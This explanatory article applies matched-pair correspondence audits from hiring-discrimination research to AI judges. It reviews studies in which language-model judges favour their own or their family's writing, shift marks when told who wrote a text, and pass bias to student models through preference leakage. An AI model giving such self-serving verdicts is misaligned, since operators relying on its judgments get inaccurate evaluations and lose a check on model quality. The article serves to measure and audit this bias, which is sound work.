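# Testing AI judges for self-preference with matched-pair correspondence audits

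## How hiring audits work, and why AI judges invite the same test

A correspondence audit is a field experiment that tests for discrimination. Researchers write fictitious applications that are equal in everything an employer has reason to care about, vary a marker of group membership such as the applicant's name, and send them to real employers. If one group of names draws more replies than the other, the names must account for the difference. Social scientists have used the method since 1969, mainly to study jobs and housing. Researchers have recently applied it to AI systems that grade or screen text. Those systems also write text, so anyone who relies on their verdicts needs to know whether they favour their own writing.

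### What ordinary data cannot show

Suppose a survey shows that Black workers earn less than white workers with the same schooling and years of experience. The gap could come from discrimination, or from something that employers saw but the survey didn't record, such as a weak reference. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), a study of American hiring, starts from the problem that researchers know far less about applicants than employers do. Asking employers is little help. In *Audit Studies*, a handbook on the method, Gaddis (2018) points out that anti-discrimination law gave employers a reason to keep quiet, and knows of no project since the late 1980s that got plainly truthful answers from them.

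Job applicants are also badly placed to detect discrimination. *Identifying Discrimination at Work* (Pager and Western, 2012) describes three young men with equivalent résumés who asked about the same sales job at a New York clothing store. The manager told the Black applicant that she had just filled the position and would call people in if the new hire did not work out. The Latino applicant heard much the same. The white applicant came last, and she told him to start at ten the next morning. None of these conversations would have looked odd by itself, and the discrimination showed only when someone compared them. The men were testers working for the researchers, and after each visit they rated their treatment on a scale of 1 to 100. Black testers gave an average of 69.6 overall and 67.5 where employers had in fact treated them differently, a difference too small to count as evidence that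 they had noticed.

### From trained testers to paper

The New York study was an in-person audit, the older form of the method. Activists and private organisations in the United States ran such audits in the 1940s and 1950s. The earliest known published study of substantial size came from England in 1968. For it, W. W. Daniel and a research team sent out matched applicants for jobs and housing, usually a white English person, a white immigrant and a Black person.

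The main task is making the testers alike. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose people of similar manner, give them equivalent life stories, train them together and coach them on likely questions. They also rotate the résumés among the testers, so that a résumé that happens to be more appealing does not always help the same person. Testers visit the employer half an hour to an hour apart and fill in a long form straight afterwards. Daniel's team hired professional actors, following the actors' union's argument that a good actor can be more convincing in a role than someone who holds it in real life.

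These studies found large gaps. In 1990 the Urban Institute, a research organisation, sent ten pairs of male students to apply for 476 advertised jobs in Washington and Chicago. According to the Los Angeles Times' 1991 report *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias*, 15% of the white applicants and 5% of the Black applicants received job offers. Pager and Western report that white testers in Milwaukee got a callback or an offer 34% of the time and Black testers 14%. In New York the rates were 31% for white testers, 25% for Latino testers and 15% for Black testers.

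But researchers can match two testers on height, dress and dialect and still miss whatever makes an interviewer warm to one and not the other. With only ten pairs, a single bad match can change the overall result, and Bertrand and Mullainathan note that results in these studies tended to differ from pair to pair. The testers also knew what the study was for. In the Urban Institute's project, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. Testers who expect rejection may unintentionally let that affect how they interview. Pager and Western's ratings are evidence against the crudest version of this worry, since their testers rarely sensed anything wrong, but the ratings cannot show that the testers behaved alike.

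Paper applicants do not behave at all, and this is why the written version won out. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the first one in Britain in 1969, sending 256 applications to 128 advertised white-collar jobs and controlling for details as small as the handwriting. In a correspondence audit the employer sees only what the researcher wrote. The researcher can publish the letters, so that readers can check the match for themselves, and can send thousands of them for the price of postage. (James Heckman's best-known objection, which concerns traits that no application shows, survives the move to paper.)

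Mailing résumés gives researchers more control, but it has drawbacks. Pager and Western observe that a mailed résumé suits an office job but would look strange for a busboy or a labourer. The method also measures only the first step of hiring, the invitation to interview, and researchers must signal race without showing the applicant's face.

### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran one of the most cited audits, and it shows the logic clearly. To make résumés that looked real but belonged to nobody, they started with real ones from two job-search websites, all more than six months old, from people in Boston and Chicago who wanted sales, administrative, clerical or customer-service work. They removed the names and contact details and gave each Boston résumé a Chicago school and a Chicago employer in the same industry, and vice versa. They also sorted the résumés into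 a stronger and a weaker pool, then widened the gap by adding a few extras to the stronger ones, such as a certificate, a foreign language or volunteer work. No résumé got all the extras, because an overqualified applicant might put employers off.

The researchers used birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to find first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked thirty people in public places in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as distinctively Black, although they were in the birth records. The final list had nine names for each combination of race and sex.

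Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads from the Sunday editions of *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune*. For most ads, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés that suited the job, then randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one of the stronger résumés and one of the weaker ones. They also randomized the street address, font, layout and cover letter style. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own phone number with a voice mailbox. The researchers counted a message or e-mail inviting the applicant to interview as a callback.

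Each employer received four résumés describing four different careers, since identical ones would have given the experiment away. The comparison was still fair because the names were assigned at random. The same résumé went out sometimes under a white-sounding name and sometimes under a Black-sounding one, so over thousands of applications the careers in the two groups were closely matched. Résumés with white-sounding names averaged 7.86 years of experience and those with Black-sounding names averaged 7.83, and 72% of the résumés in each group listed a college degree.

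Each group of names went out on 2,435 résumés. White names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, or about 235 callbacks, and Black names 6.45% of the time, or about 157. There are two ordinary ways to state the gap:

- as a difference, 9.65 − 6.45 = 3.20 percentage points;
- as a ratio, 9.65 ÷ 6.45 = 1.50, or 50% more callbacks for white names.

The difference and the ratio describe the same 78 or so missing callbacks, but the ratio sounds much larger because callbacks were rare for everybody. An applicant with a white name would have to send about 10 applications to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If each résumé counts as an independent draw, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap) is about 0.78 points, and the observed gap is four times that. The gap also appeared separately in both cities, with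 a ratio of 1.49 in Chicago and 1.50 in Boston.

Employers treated applicants equally for about 88% of the ads, nearly always because they called nobody back. White applicants got more callbacks at 111 employers and Black applicants at 46. All the information about discrimination comes from those 157 unequal cases, and the 88% figure alone would make the labour market look close to fair.

Callback rates varied a good deal from name to name. Among the white women's names, they ran from 7.9% for Emily to 13.1% for Carrie and Kristen. Among the Black women's names, they ran from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, with Lakisha at 5.5%. Among the men's names, the rates were 5.9% for Todd, 7.8% for Greg and 15.9% for Brad, against 3.0% for Rasheed, 6.6% for Jamal and 9.6% for Jermaine. Ebony's rate was higher than Emily's, but comparisons between single names are unreliable because each male name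 went out on only about 70 résumés and each female name on about 200, which gives each rate a standard error of roughly two to three points. The spread was wider than chance would readily produce only among the Black women's names.

But a name can signal class as well as race, and employers may have assumed that an applicant named "Latonya" came from a poor family. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this explanation using birth records that listed the mother's education. If class drove the result, names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each group. The correlation was slightly or moderately negative in all four groups, and in none was it statistically significant. With nine names per group, the test could detect only a strong pattern, so it weakens the class explanation but does not rule it out.

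In a later and larger audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, with up to 125 jobs per company and four matched pairs per job. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely between companies, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Sending hundreds of applications to the same company makes it possible to begin to measure discrimination by that company, whereas the 2004 design, with only a few résumés per employer, measured it across a labour market. An audit of a particular AI system is like the 2022 study in that it tests an individual decision-maker.

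### Why an employer might discriminate

Economists usually separate two explanations for discrimination. One is taste-based discrimination, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker, in which employers (or their customers or staff) dislike dealing with a group and will give something up to avoid it. The textbook chapter *The Economics of Discrimination* gives the example of landlords who rent only to people of a certain race or religion although they could charge more in a wider market. Under this explanation, employers would lose more by rejecting a better applicant, so the racial gap should shrink among strong résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that it grew, from 2.3 points among weaker résumés to 4.1 among stronger ones.

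In statistical discrimination, employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they rely on what they believe about the applicant's group, even if they don't dislike that group. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s. If employers marked Black applicants down for lack of information, extra credentials should have helped those applicants most, but stronger résumés raised callbacks by 27% for white names and 8% for Black names. A variant in which employers trust the same credential less when a Black applicant holds it fits these results better, though Bertrand and Mullainathan doubt that it applies to credentials as easy to verify as a software certificate. They suggest that some employers may stop reading at the name. American law forbids hiring by race whether the motive is dislike or statistical inference, and a gap in callbacks alone cannot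 show which motive caused it.

### Judges that also write

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text in response to written instructions. An AI judge is a language model used to evaluate text. The operator supplies the text and the criteria, and asks for a verdict in one of three formats. In scoring, the judge gives a single text a mark, such as 7 out of 10. In ranking, it puts several texts in order. In pairwise choice, it names the better of two texts. Favouritism would show up as higher average marks in scoring, better places in ranking, or more wins in pairwise choice than the texts deserve.

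Developers adopted AI judges because checking whether a new model answers better than the old one can mean comparing thousands of open-ended answers with no answer key, which is slow for people to do. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, trace the term "LLM-as-a-judge" to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, in which strong large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Developers also use judges to choose which texts a model should learn from, so a judge's bias can pass into the next model. Employers use language models to screen and rank résumés, while applicants use them to write résumés. Social media companies and academic conferences have begun to use the same tools on text that their users may have drafted with them.

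So the judge will often evaluate its own writing. Self-preference is a judge's extra favour for text written by the same model, beyond what the text's quality justifies. Suppose a judge picks its own text over a rival's in 70 of 100 pairs. If competent independent graders also prefer its text in 60 of them, most of that success is deserved, and only the excess of 10 needs explaining.

A judge may also show this extra favour for text by other models in its family, which is called family preference. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of architecture, data or training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini belong to one family, and Meta's Llama models belong to another.

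When a judge gives its own texts higher marks than other texts, a raw tally of verdicts can't show whether the judge is partial or the model writes better. Wage surveys have a similar problem. Matched pairs solved it for employers, and AI judges are easier to test in practice. Because a judge reads only text, the experiment needs no actors or voice mailboxes. Researchers can give the same judge thousands of pairs without taking up hiring managers' time with fictitious applicants. Xu and colleagues have already run a résumé experiment of this kind on AI screeners.

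Most parts of the hiring experiment carry over easily, but the name swap does not. Bertrand and Mullainathan could replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" on a résumé without changing the career it described. Nobody can change the author of a text in the same way, because authorship shows in the choice of words, the order of the points and what the writer left out. A different model would write a different text, which may be better or worse.

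| Hiring audit | Audit of an AI judge |
|---|---|
| Employer | Judge |
| Applicant, as the résumé presents them | Candidate text |
| Name on the résumé | Authorship of the text (**the difficult one**) |
| Callback | Verdict: a score, a rank or a choice |

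## Deciding what to measure, and which assumptions carry over

A hiring audit estimates how an employer would have treated the same applicant if race, and only race, had been different. For an AI judge, the matching quantity is the verdict on a text had the judge's own family written it, minus the verdict had another author written it, with the text's merit unchanged. For a judge J and a level of merit m:

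effect of authorship = V(J, own family, m) − V(J, other author, m)

V is the average verdict over many questions. It can be an average mark, an average rank, or the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the text over a given rival. The effect is self-preference if "own family" means J itself, and family preference if it means another model in J's family. Merit is whatever the operator wants the judge to reward, such as accuracy in a medical answer.

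An audit also needs to specify whose writing the judge's own is compared with. In the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 69% against those of Llama 3.3 but by only 28% against those of GPT-4o. A single figure for DeepSeek's self-preference would hide that difference.

### Can a group trait be a treatment?

Scholars of discrimination have long debated whether such a quantity makes sense for race. The lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) starts from the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 maxim, "No causation without manipulation." Researchers cannot randomly assign race. Almost everything else about a person also comes after it, so comparing only people with equal schooling may remove part of the effect of race, a problem statisticians call post-treatment bias.

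Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, answer both objections by defining the treatment as the employer's perception of race, not the applicant's race itself. The treatment begins when the employer first perceives race, so a researcher may hold equal anything settled earlier, such as schooling. In a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner adds a condition: we must be willing to excuse the decision maker for what happened earlier. We usually excuse an employer for applicants' earlier schooling. We might not excuse a university that spends less on women's teams because its female students show less interest in sport, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest.

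Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which a researcher can change. They identify two designs that can support causal claims. One exposes people to a racial cue, such as a name. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one changeable element.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, finds both accounts incomplete. An audit works even if no one knows who on a hiring committee noticed the name, or when. A name is also a signal of race rather than a part of it, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped names that people did not read as Black. On Weinberger's account, an audit sets the signal to what it would have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group. The result matters because the signal is correlated with group membership outside the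 experiment.

Holland's objection does not apply to the authorship of a machine-written text, because a researcher can choose at random which model answers the question. The post-treatment problem remains, because the author also determines the quality of the text. Authorship therefore affects the verdict both through quality and independently of it, and the audit is meant to measure only the second effect. Greiner's rule about timing helps here because the text is finished before the judge reads it, and a judge is not at fault for rewarding a good text.

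The assumption about perception carries over less well. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by larger ones, then used the larger ones as judges. Most judges favoured the small models that had learned from them, but were about as accurate as random guessing when asked to recognise those models' answers. A simple classifier trained to tell the small models apart was right 82.4% of the time. So the texts carried traces of their origin, and judges could favour them without being able to identify it. An audit that defined the treatment as "the judge believes it wrote this" would miss this favouritism.

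It is more useful to measure the bundle of features together. Li and colleagues rewrote answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. Removing either style or formatting cut the judges' favour by nearly half for students of GPT and Gemini, but by less than a quarter for students of Llama and Gemini.

A formatting habit can be typical of a model family and also help the reader. *What is perceived when race is perceived* raises the same difficulty for people, arguing that perceptions of race and of other relevant features often form together, so separating their effects is a mistake. For text, auditors have to decide which features count as merit before they collect verdicts. A judge that rewards clear headings is doing its job if headings count as merit, but otherwise that reward may be part of the self-preference being measured.

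### Four common measures and the target

The earlier example of a judge that picks its own text in 70 of 100 pairs, when competent readers prefer it in 60, can be extended to show how the usual measures come apart. Call the judge A and the rival author B, and suppose the following:

- Two outside judges read the same pairs with the authors hidden. Judge B picks A's text 50 times and judge C picks it 62 times, an average of 56.
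- Judge A reads the pairs again with labels. It picks A's text 75 times when the label says that A wrote it, and 67 times when the label names another model.
- An unrelated model, K, answers the same questions exactly as well as A. Judge A picks K's text over B's 66 times.

| Measure | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| How often the judge picks its own text | 70 of 100 | 70 |
| That rate minus the deserved rate | 70 − 60 | 10 |
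| Own-judge lift | 70 − 56 | 14 |
| Effect of an authorship label | 75 − 67 | 8 |
| Target: own text against an equally good text by K | 70 − 66 | 4 |

The rate of 70 would fall if A became a worse writer, even if nothing about its judging changed. Subtracting the deserved rate fixes this, but the ten excess points still include ordinary judging error. Judge A also picks K's texts in 66 pairs when they deserve to win only 60, perhaps because B writes tersely and A underrates short answers. Six of the ten points therefore have nothing to do with who wrote the text.

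Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the excess into unearned credit and unrecognised merit. If A picks its own text in 18 of the 40 pairs where it is worse, and rejects it in 8 of the 60 where it is better, the excess is 18 − 8 = 10. They define self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior text than a similarly inferior text by someone else. This is the target quantity restricted to pairs the judge should have lost. When they reran earlier experiments with this comparison, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

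The own-judge lift compares judges, so it also reflects the other judges' biases. Judge B presumably favours B's texts, which lowers the outside average. Compared with judge C alone, the lift would be 8. The label effect measures how a judge responds to being told who wrote the text, and most judges in use aren't told.

Published figures also use different scales. Xu and colleagues take the rate at which a judge picks its own text and subtract the rate at which it picks the other, so judge A's 70% would be 70 − 30 = 40 points in their raw measure. Their highest figure for AI judges comparing their own summaries with human ones is 82% on that scale, which means the judge picked its own summary about 91 times in 100.

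The measures disagree in real data as well. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from American physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing the authors' names. Four of the judges show the pattern:

| Judge | Own answer ranked above a competitor's | Own-judge lift in rank (places) | Own-judge lift in score (0–5 scale) |
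|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.73 | +0.64 |

Win rate reflects the quality of a judge's own answers as well as its partiality. Opus looks the most partial by this measure and Qwen looks modest, but the outside judges also put Opus first, and Qwen's answers were among the weakest. Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the outside judges did but still ranked them more than two places higher, which could happen if it marks everyone severely. Ansari and colleagues prefer ranks for this reason, since half a point means more from a strict judge than from a generous one. But ranks limit how much partiality can show. The outside judges placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so even ranking them first every time would have given Opus a lift of only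 about 1. Its lift of 0.97 is close to that maximum, so comparing it with Sol's 2.94 is little help in judging which of the two is more partial.

Labels can affect judges' ratings when hidden authorship does not, and the reverse can also happen. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rate one another's selections, so that judges couldn't identify a model by its prose. With authorship hidden, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks, the average self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. But telling a judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, raised the selection's marks by 0.29 to 0.57 points, whichever model had made it. Ansari and colleagues found a clear lift of 1.24 places with names hidden,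 which shrank slightly to 1.15 when they revealed the names.

Real names also carry reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's texts scored 60% under their true label but about 18% when labeled "Gemini".

### What the hiring audit takes for granted

Reading a gap in callbacks as discrimination rests on six assumptions. All of them come under strain when a model judges its own kind.

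1. The marker can change alone. Otherwise employers might be reacting to whatever changed with it, as when a name suggests social class. A different author changes the whole text. Only a stated label can change by itself, and the label effect is a different quantity from the target.

2. The two applications have equal merit. If one is better, a gap can appear without any discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan achieved equality on average by sending the same résumés out under both kinds of name, but a text cannot have two real authors. Random assignment does not solve this, because a model that writes better will do so whichever questions it gets. The auditor has to measure quality and match on it.

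3. Differences that the researcher could not match have the same spread in both groups. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, warns that audits depend on this unverified assumption, and can find discrimination where there is none or hide it where it exists. If employers call only applicants who clear a high bar, the group with more varied unseen qualities will clear it more often, even when the averages are equal. A judge may likewise be surer about a text in a familiar style than about a stranger's, and on hard questions that difference could look like favour.

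4. The employer does not know about the test. An employer who suspected an audit might behave unusually well. A model has only its instructions and the texts to go on, and these can reveal the purpose. Ansari and colleagues told their judges not to work out which model had written an answer, which also told them that authorship mattered. A realistic task with no such hint is safer.

5. The employer's standards and the applicant's résumé have separate origins. Hiring researchers rarely need to state this, because employers do not write the résumés they receive. If they did, a callback might only mean that they liked their own work. One training process shapes both what a model writes and what it rewards, so its text can do well by its own standards without any recognition taking place. Outside standards are needed to tell whether the text deserved it.

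6. There are many judges, some of them outside the group. With many employers, individual quirks average out, and the outsiders show how an application fares without any group tie. A thousand verdicts from one model are still the verdicts of one judge. The eight judges used by Ansari and colleagues came from four families, all of which had answers in the contest, so none was neutral. Crossing judges with authors helps, but it cannot create more families.

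*Causation and Manipulation, V*, another of Greiner's posts, argues that the perception approach works for a specific decision maker, such as a firm facing a lawsuit, but fails for "the set of all employers in the United States". A named version of a model with fixed instructions is about as specific as a decision maker can be, which partly offsets the difficulty with the last assumption.

### How closely judge and author can be related

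Human recruiters often judge members of their own group. A recruiter may warm to an applicant from the same town or university, and the two may share habits of speech and ideas about what sounds professional, but they acquired these separately. When a model judges its own text, the weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) that made each word likely also produce the verdict.

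Some of this closeness is measurable. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. On average, the judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Sharing a home town with an applicant would not let a recruiter predict the applicant's next word that well.

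The judge and the writer are most closely related when they are the same model, and next most closely when they are siblings, which belong to one family but have different weights. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge evaluate its own text, but judges from all four families still favored their siblings by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Ansari and colleagues compared judges within a family with judges outside it and found a lift of 1.27 places. They caution that this average includes each answer's actual author as a judge, so it cannot isolate favour between siblings. Siblings probably do favour each other, though, because including siblings that showed no favour would have roughly halved the own-model lift of 1.22 places, and the figure stayed about the same.

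A model can also learn from another model's outputs, even when the two come from different companies. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of the small model Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and had the two larger models judge the copies against each other. Their leakage score compares the win rate that a student gets from its teacher with the average of the rates from both judges. If the teacher gives its student 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the student's score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%. The published score averages the results for the two students. Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the teacher:

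| Relation between the judge and the student's teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Siblings from the same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) | 8.9% |
| Siblings from different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.8% |

Judges' favouritism was almost as strong after two rounds of training one model on another's output, but it was weaker between models of the same brand. A shared brand may therefore be a worse sign that two models are related than a shared source of training data. The low score for models from different series is harder to interpret, because those judges were older and may have been less consistent. Teachers also don't always favour their students. When the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score for the Mistral students was −0.1%.

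An audit can record both kinds of descent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, lists whether each judge is from the same family as the model under test and, separately, whether it is from the same family as the source of that model's training data. Google's Gemma is from neither family and serves as the neutral control.

The loosest relation is overlapping training data. Most language models learn from large collections of web text, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and it need not produce any favour. Training on text written by other models is a greater concern. When Li and colleagues mixed one teacher's answers with other material, leakage rose and fell with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Most developers do not disclose their training data, and even an outside judge from another company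 may have trained on the answers of the model it is judging.

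## Choosing what to vary: the author's label or the text itself

An auditor can vary the author of a text in two ways. A label design keeps the text fixed and changes only the stated author, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan kept the résumé and changed the name. A text design hides the author and compares texts that different models wrote. Label designs are easy to run and give tight control, but most judges never see an author label. Text designs are closer to a judge's ordinary work, but everything else about the text can change along with the author.

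### Swapping the names

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* copies the name swap most literally. Saraf and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to write short blog posts on the same ten titles. Each model then judged all thirty posts with no names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. In one false set, ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name, Gemini's carried Claude's, and Claude's carried ChatGPT's. The other set rotated the names the opposite way. The judges voted for the best post on each title, so a judge with no preference would vote for its own about a third of the time.

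| Judge | Votes for its own posts, no names | Under its own name | Under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |

All three judges leaned towards their own posts when they saw no names. Once names appeared, Claude's name helped a post and Gemini's hurt it. Even Gemini almost stopped voting for its own posts when they carried its name, and voted for them again when they carried Claude's. Saraf and colleagues write that judges in one of the false-name rounds favoured posts they believed to be their own. Their figures for that round don't fit this account, because Claude gave 54% of its votes to its own posts, which were labelled "ChatGPT", and Gemini gave 51% to its own posts, which were labelled "Claude".

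A model's name therefore raises the same problem as "Latonya" on a résumé, because it marks the group but also carries a reputation, and a judge may react to either. The size of the effect also depends on the form of the verdict. False names moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points, but the judges' marks for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12. A vote can exaggerate a small preference because even a slight one can decide a close contest. All these figures are imprecise because the test used only ten titles.

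*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used larger samples and found smaller effects. It put the label in a file name and used much newer judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each judge scored the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four without AI help. Every document appeared under six file names, such as "Document.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md", and each judge scored each pairing of document and file name 152 times. Gemini scored documents 0.05 points higher when the file name contained its own family's name rather than a rival's, while GPT scored them 0.04 points lower and Claude 0.10 points lower.

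Those averages combine results that varied widely between documents. Claude marked a book extract 0.56 points lower under its own name than under a rival's, and marked an exam answer 0.75 points higher. An auditor who tested Claude on only one of these documents could have reported strong self-preference or the reverse, depending on the document, with hundreds of repetitions to support the claim. Repeating the test on one text reduces the noise in that result, but it doesn't show how the judge treats other texts.

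The effect of author labels can also run opposite to the preference a judge shows without them. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen AI models and 556 people then chose which version better matched the intended style.

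| Share choosing the AI version | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| True labels | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels moved the AI judges by 34 points and the people by 14. Plain labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") had a similar effect on the AI judges, so Queneau's fame does not explain the shift. An auditor who relied on these labels would conclude that AI judges are biased against AI writing. But in the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, where judges saw no labels, most of them strongly preferred AI writing.

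### Removing the brand and the prose

Chae and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude the effects of both model names' reputations and differences in prose style. They had ten models choose story elements from a shared list of 200, each a single sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a matter of style. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements, for 300 selections in all. Because the models chose from the same sentences, their prose style could not identify them, but a simple classifier still identified the right model from its selections 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

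All ten models then marked all 300 selections three times without labels, which made 9,000 runs. They used a seven-point scale for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's selections among the best. To separate favour from merit, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

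mark = overall average + judge's severity + selecting model's quality + quirks of this selection + β (only if the judge made the selection)

The last term, β, is the self-preference that remains after accounting for the other terms. With all ten judges, β was +0.18. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections, and put at least 81% of their marks on two neighbouring points of the scale. Such a judge can appear to favour its own selections when it is only giving them its usual mark. If those selections are weak, the statistical model predicts that the judge will mark them down as the other judges do, so its usual mark is treated as self-preference. Without these two judges, β fell to +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

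Dropping two judges changed the conclusion, so it is fair to ask whether the exclusion produced it. The researchers also analysed all ten judges with a separate β for each. The average stayed at +0.18, but the interval widened to [−0.08, 0.44], so the data no longer showed an average self-preference. The judges varied considerably, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. An average near zero is therefore little reassurance to anyone using one particular judge, whose self-preference could be well above or below the average.

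For the labelled experiment, the researchers paired one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the same judge had given almost the same mark without labels. They found 40 such pairs for each judge. The judge then marked every selection twice, once with a note calling it "your own selection" and once with a note attributing it to another language model. No brand name appeared anywhere. With three repetitions, this came to 4,800 runs.

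| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge really made it | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model really made it | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Within each row, the label added a little over 0.4 points. Within each column, the true source made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen pairs that each judge already scored alike, so the rows were bound to be nearly equal, and their similarity is not independent evidence that the judges were fair. The evidence about hidden authorship comes from the 9,000 unlabelled runs.

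Those runs also supply a baseline, which shows where the gap of 0.4 came from. Relative to it, six judges raised marks for selections labelled as theirs and lowered them for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised marks for their "own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered marks for the others, by 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. An audit without an unlabelled condition could not have told these patterns apart.

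The effect also appeared in ordinary prose but was smaller. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals, asked a separate model to even out their style, and repeated the labelled experiment on a ten-point scale. The judge's own label raised the overall mark by 0.20 points and the novelty mark by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility mark by 0.12, so averaging across criteria would have hidden part of the label's influence.

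### Most judges see no label

A company that uses a model to grade answers or screen résumés normally shows it only the text. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that real judges often aren't told who wrote a text, and that their experiments don't show how judges respond to subtler clues such as style. Author names may matter little even when they are available, since revealing them barely changed self-preference among the medical judges that Ansari and colleagues tested.

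Some systems do tell a judge who wrote the text. In self-refinement, a model criticises and improves its own draft, often within a single conversation that makes the authorship plain. File names and document metadata can give it away too. A label design suits these systems, provided that the auditor delivers the label in the way the real system does. When Popov put an exam answer and its file name directly into the instructions, Claude's name raised Claude's mark from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude opened the same answer as an uploaded file, its name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. (The software around the model differed as well, and this was an exploratory check on one document.)

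Popov's second study measured both effects on the same judges. GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote 90 texts from 30 briefs, and the three judges marked them under eight file names. The table shows how much each judge favoured its own family's texts when the file name was neutral, after adjusting for how strict the judge was and how good the author was. It also shows the extra effect of putting the family's name in the file name instead of a rival's.

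| Judge | Own family's text, neutral file name | Own family's name on that text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

For all three judges, the text's hidden author mattered more than the name shown to the judge. An audit that varied only the label would have found almost nothing wrong with GPT and would have missed Claude's tendency to mark its own family down. These estimates rest on only three judges and three families, but they show why an auditor can't substitute a label effect for a comparison of real texts.

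### Exchanging the text: the résumé experiment

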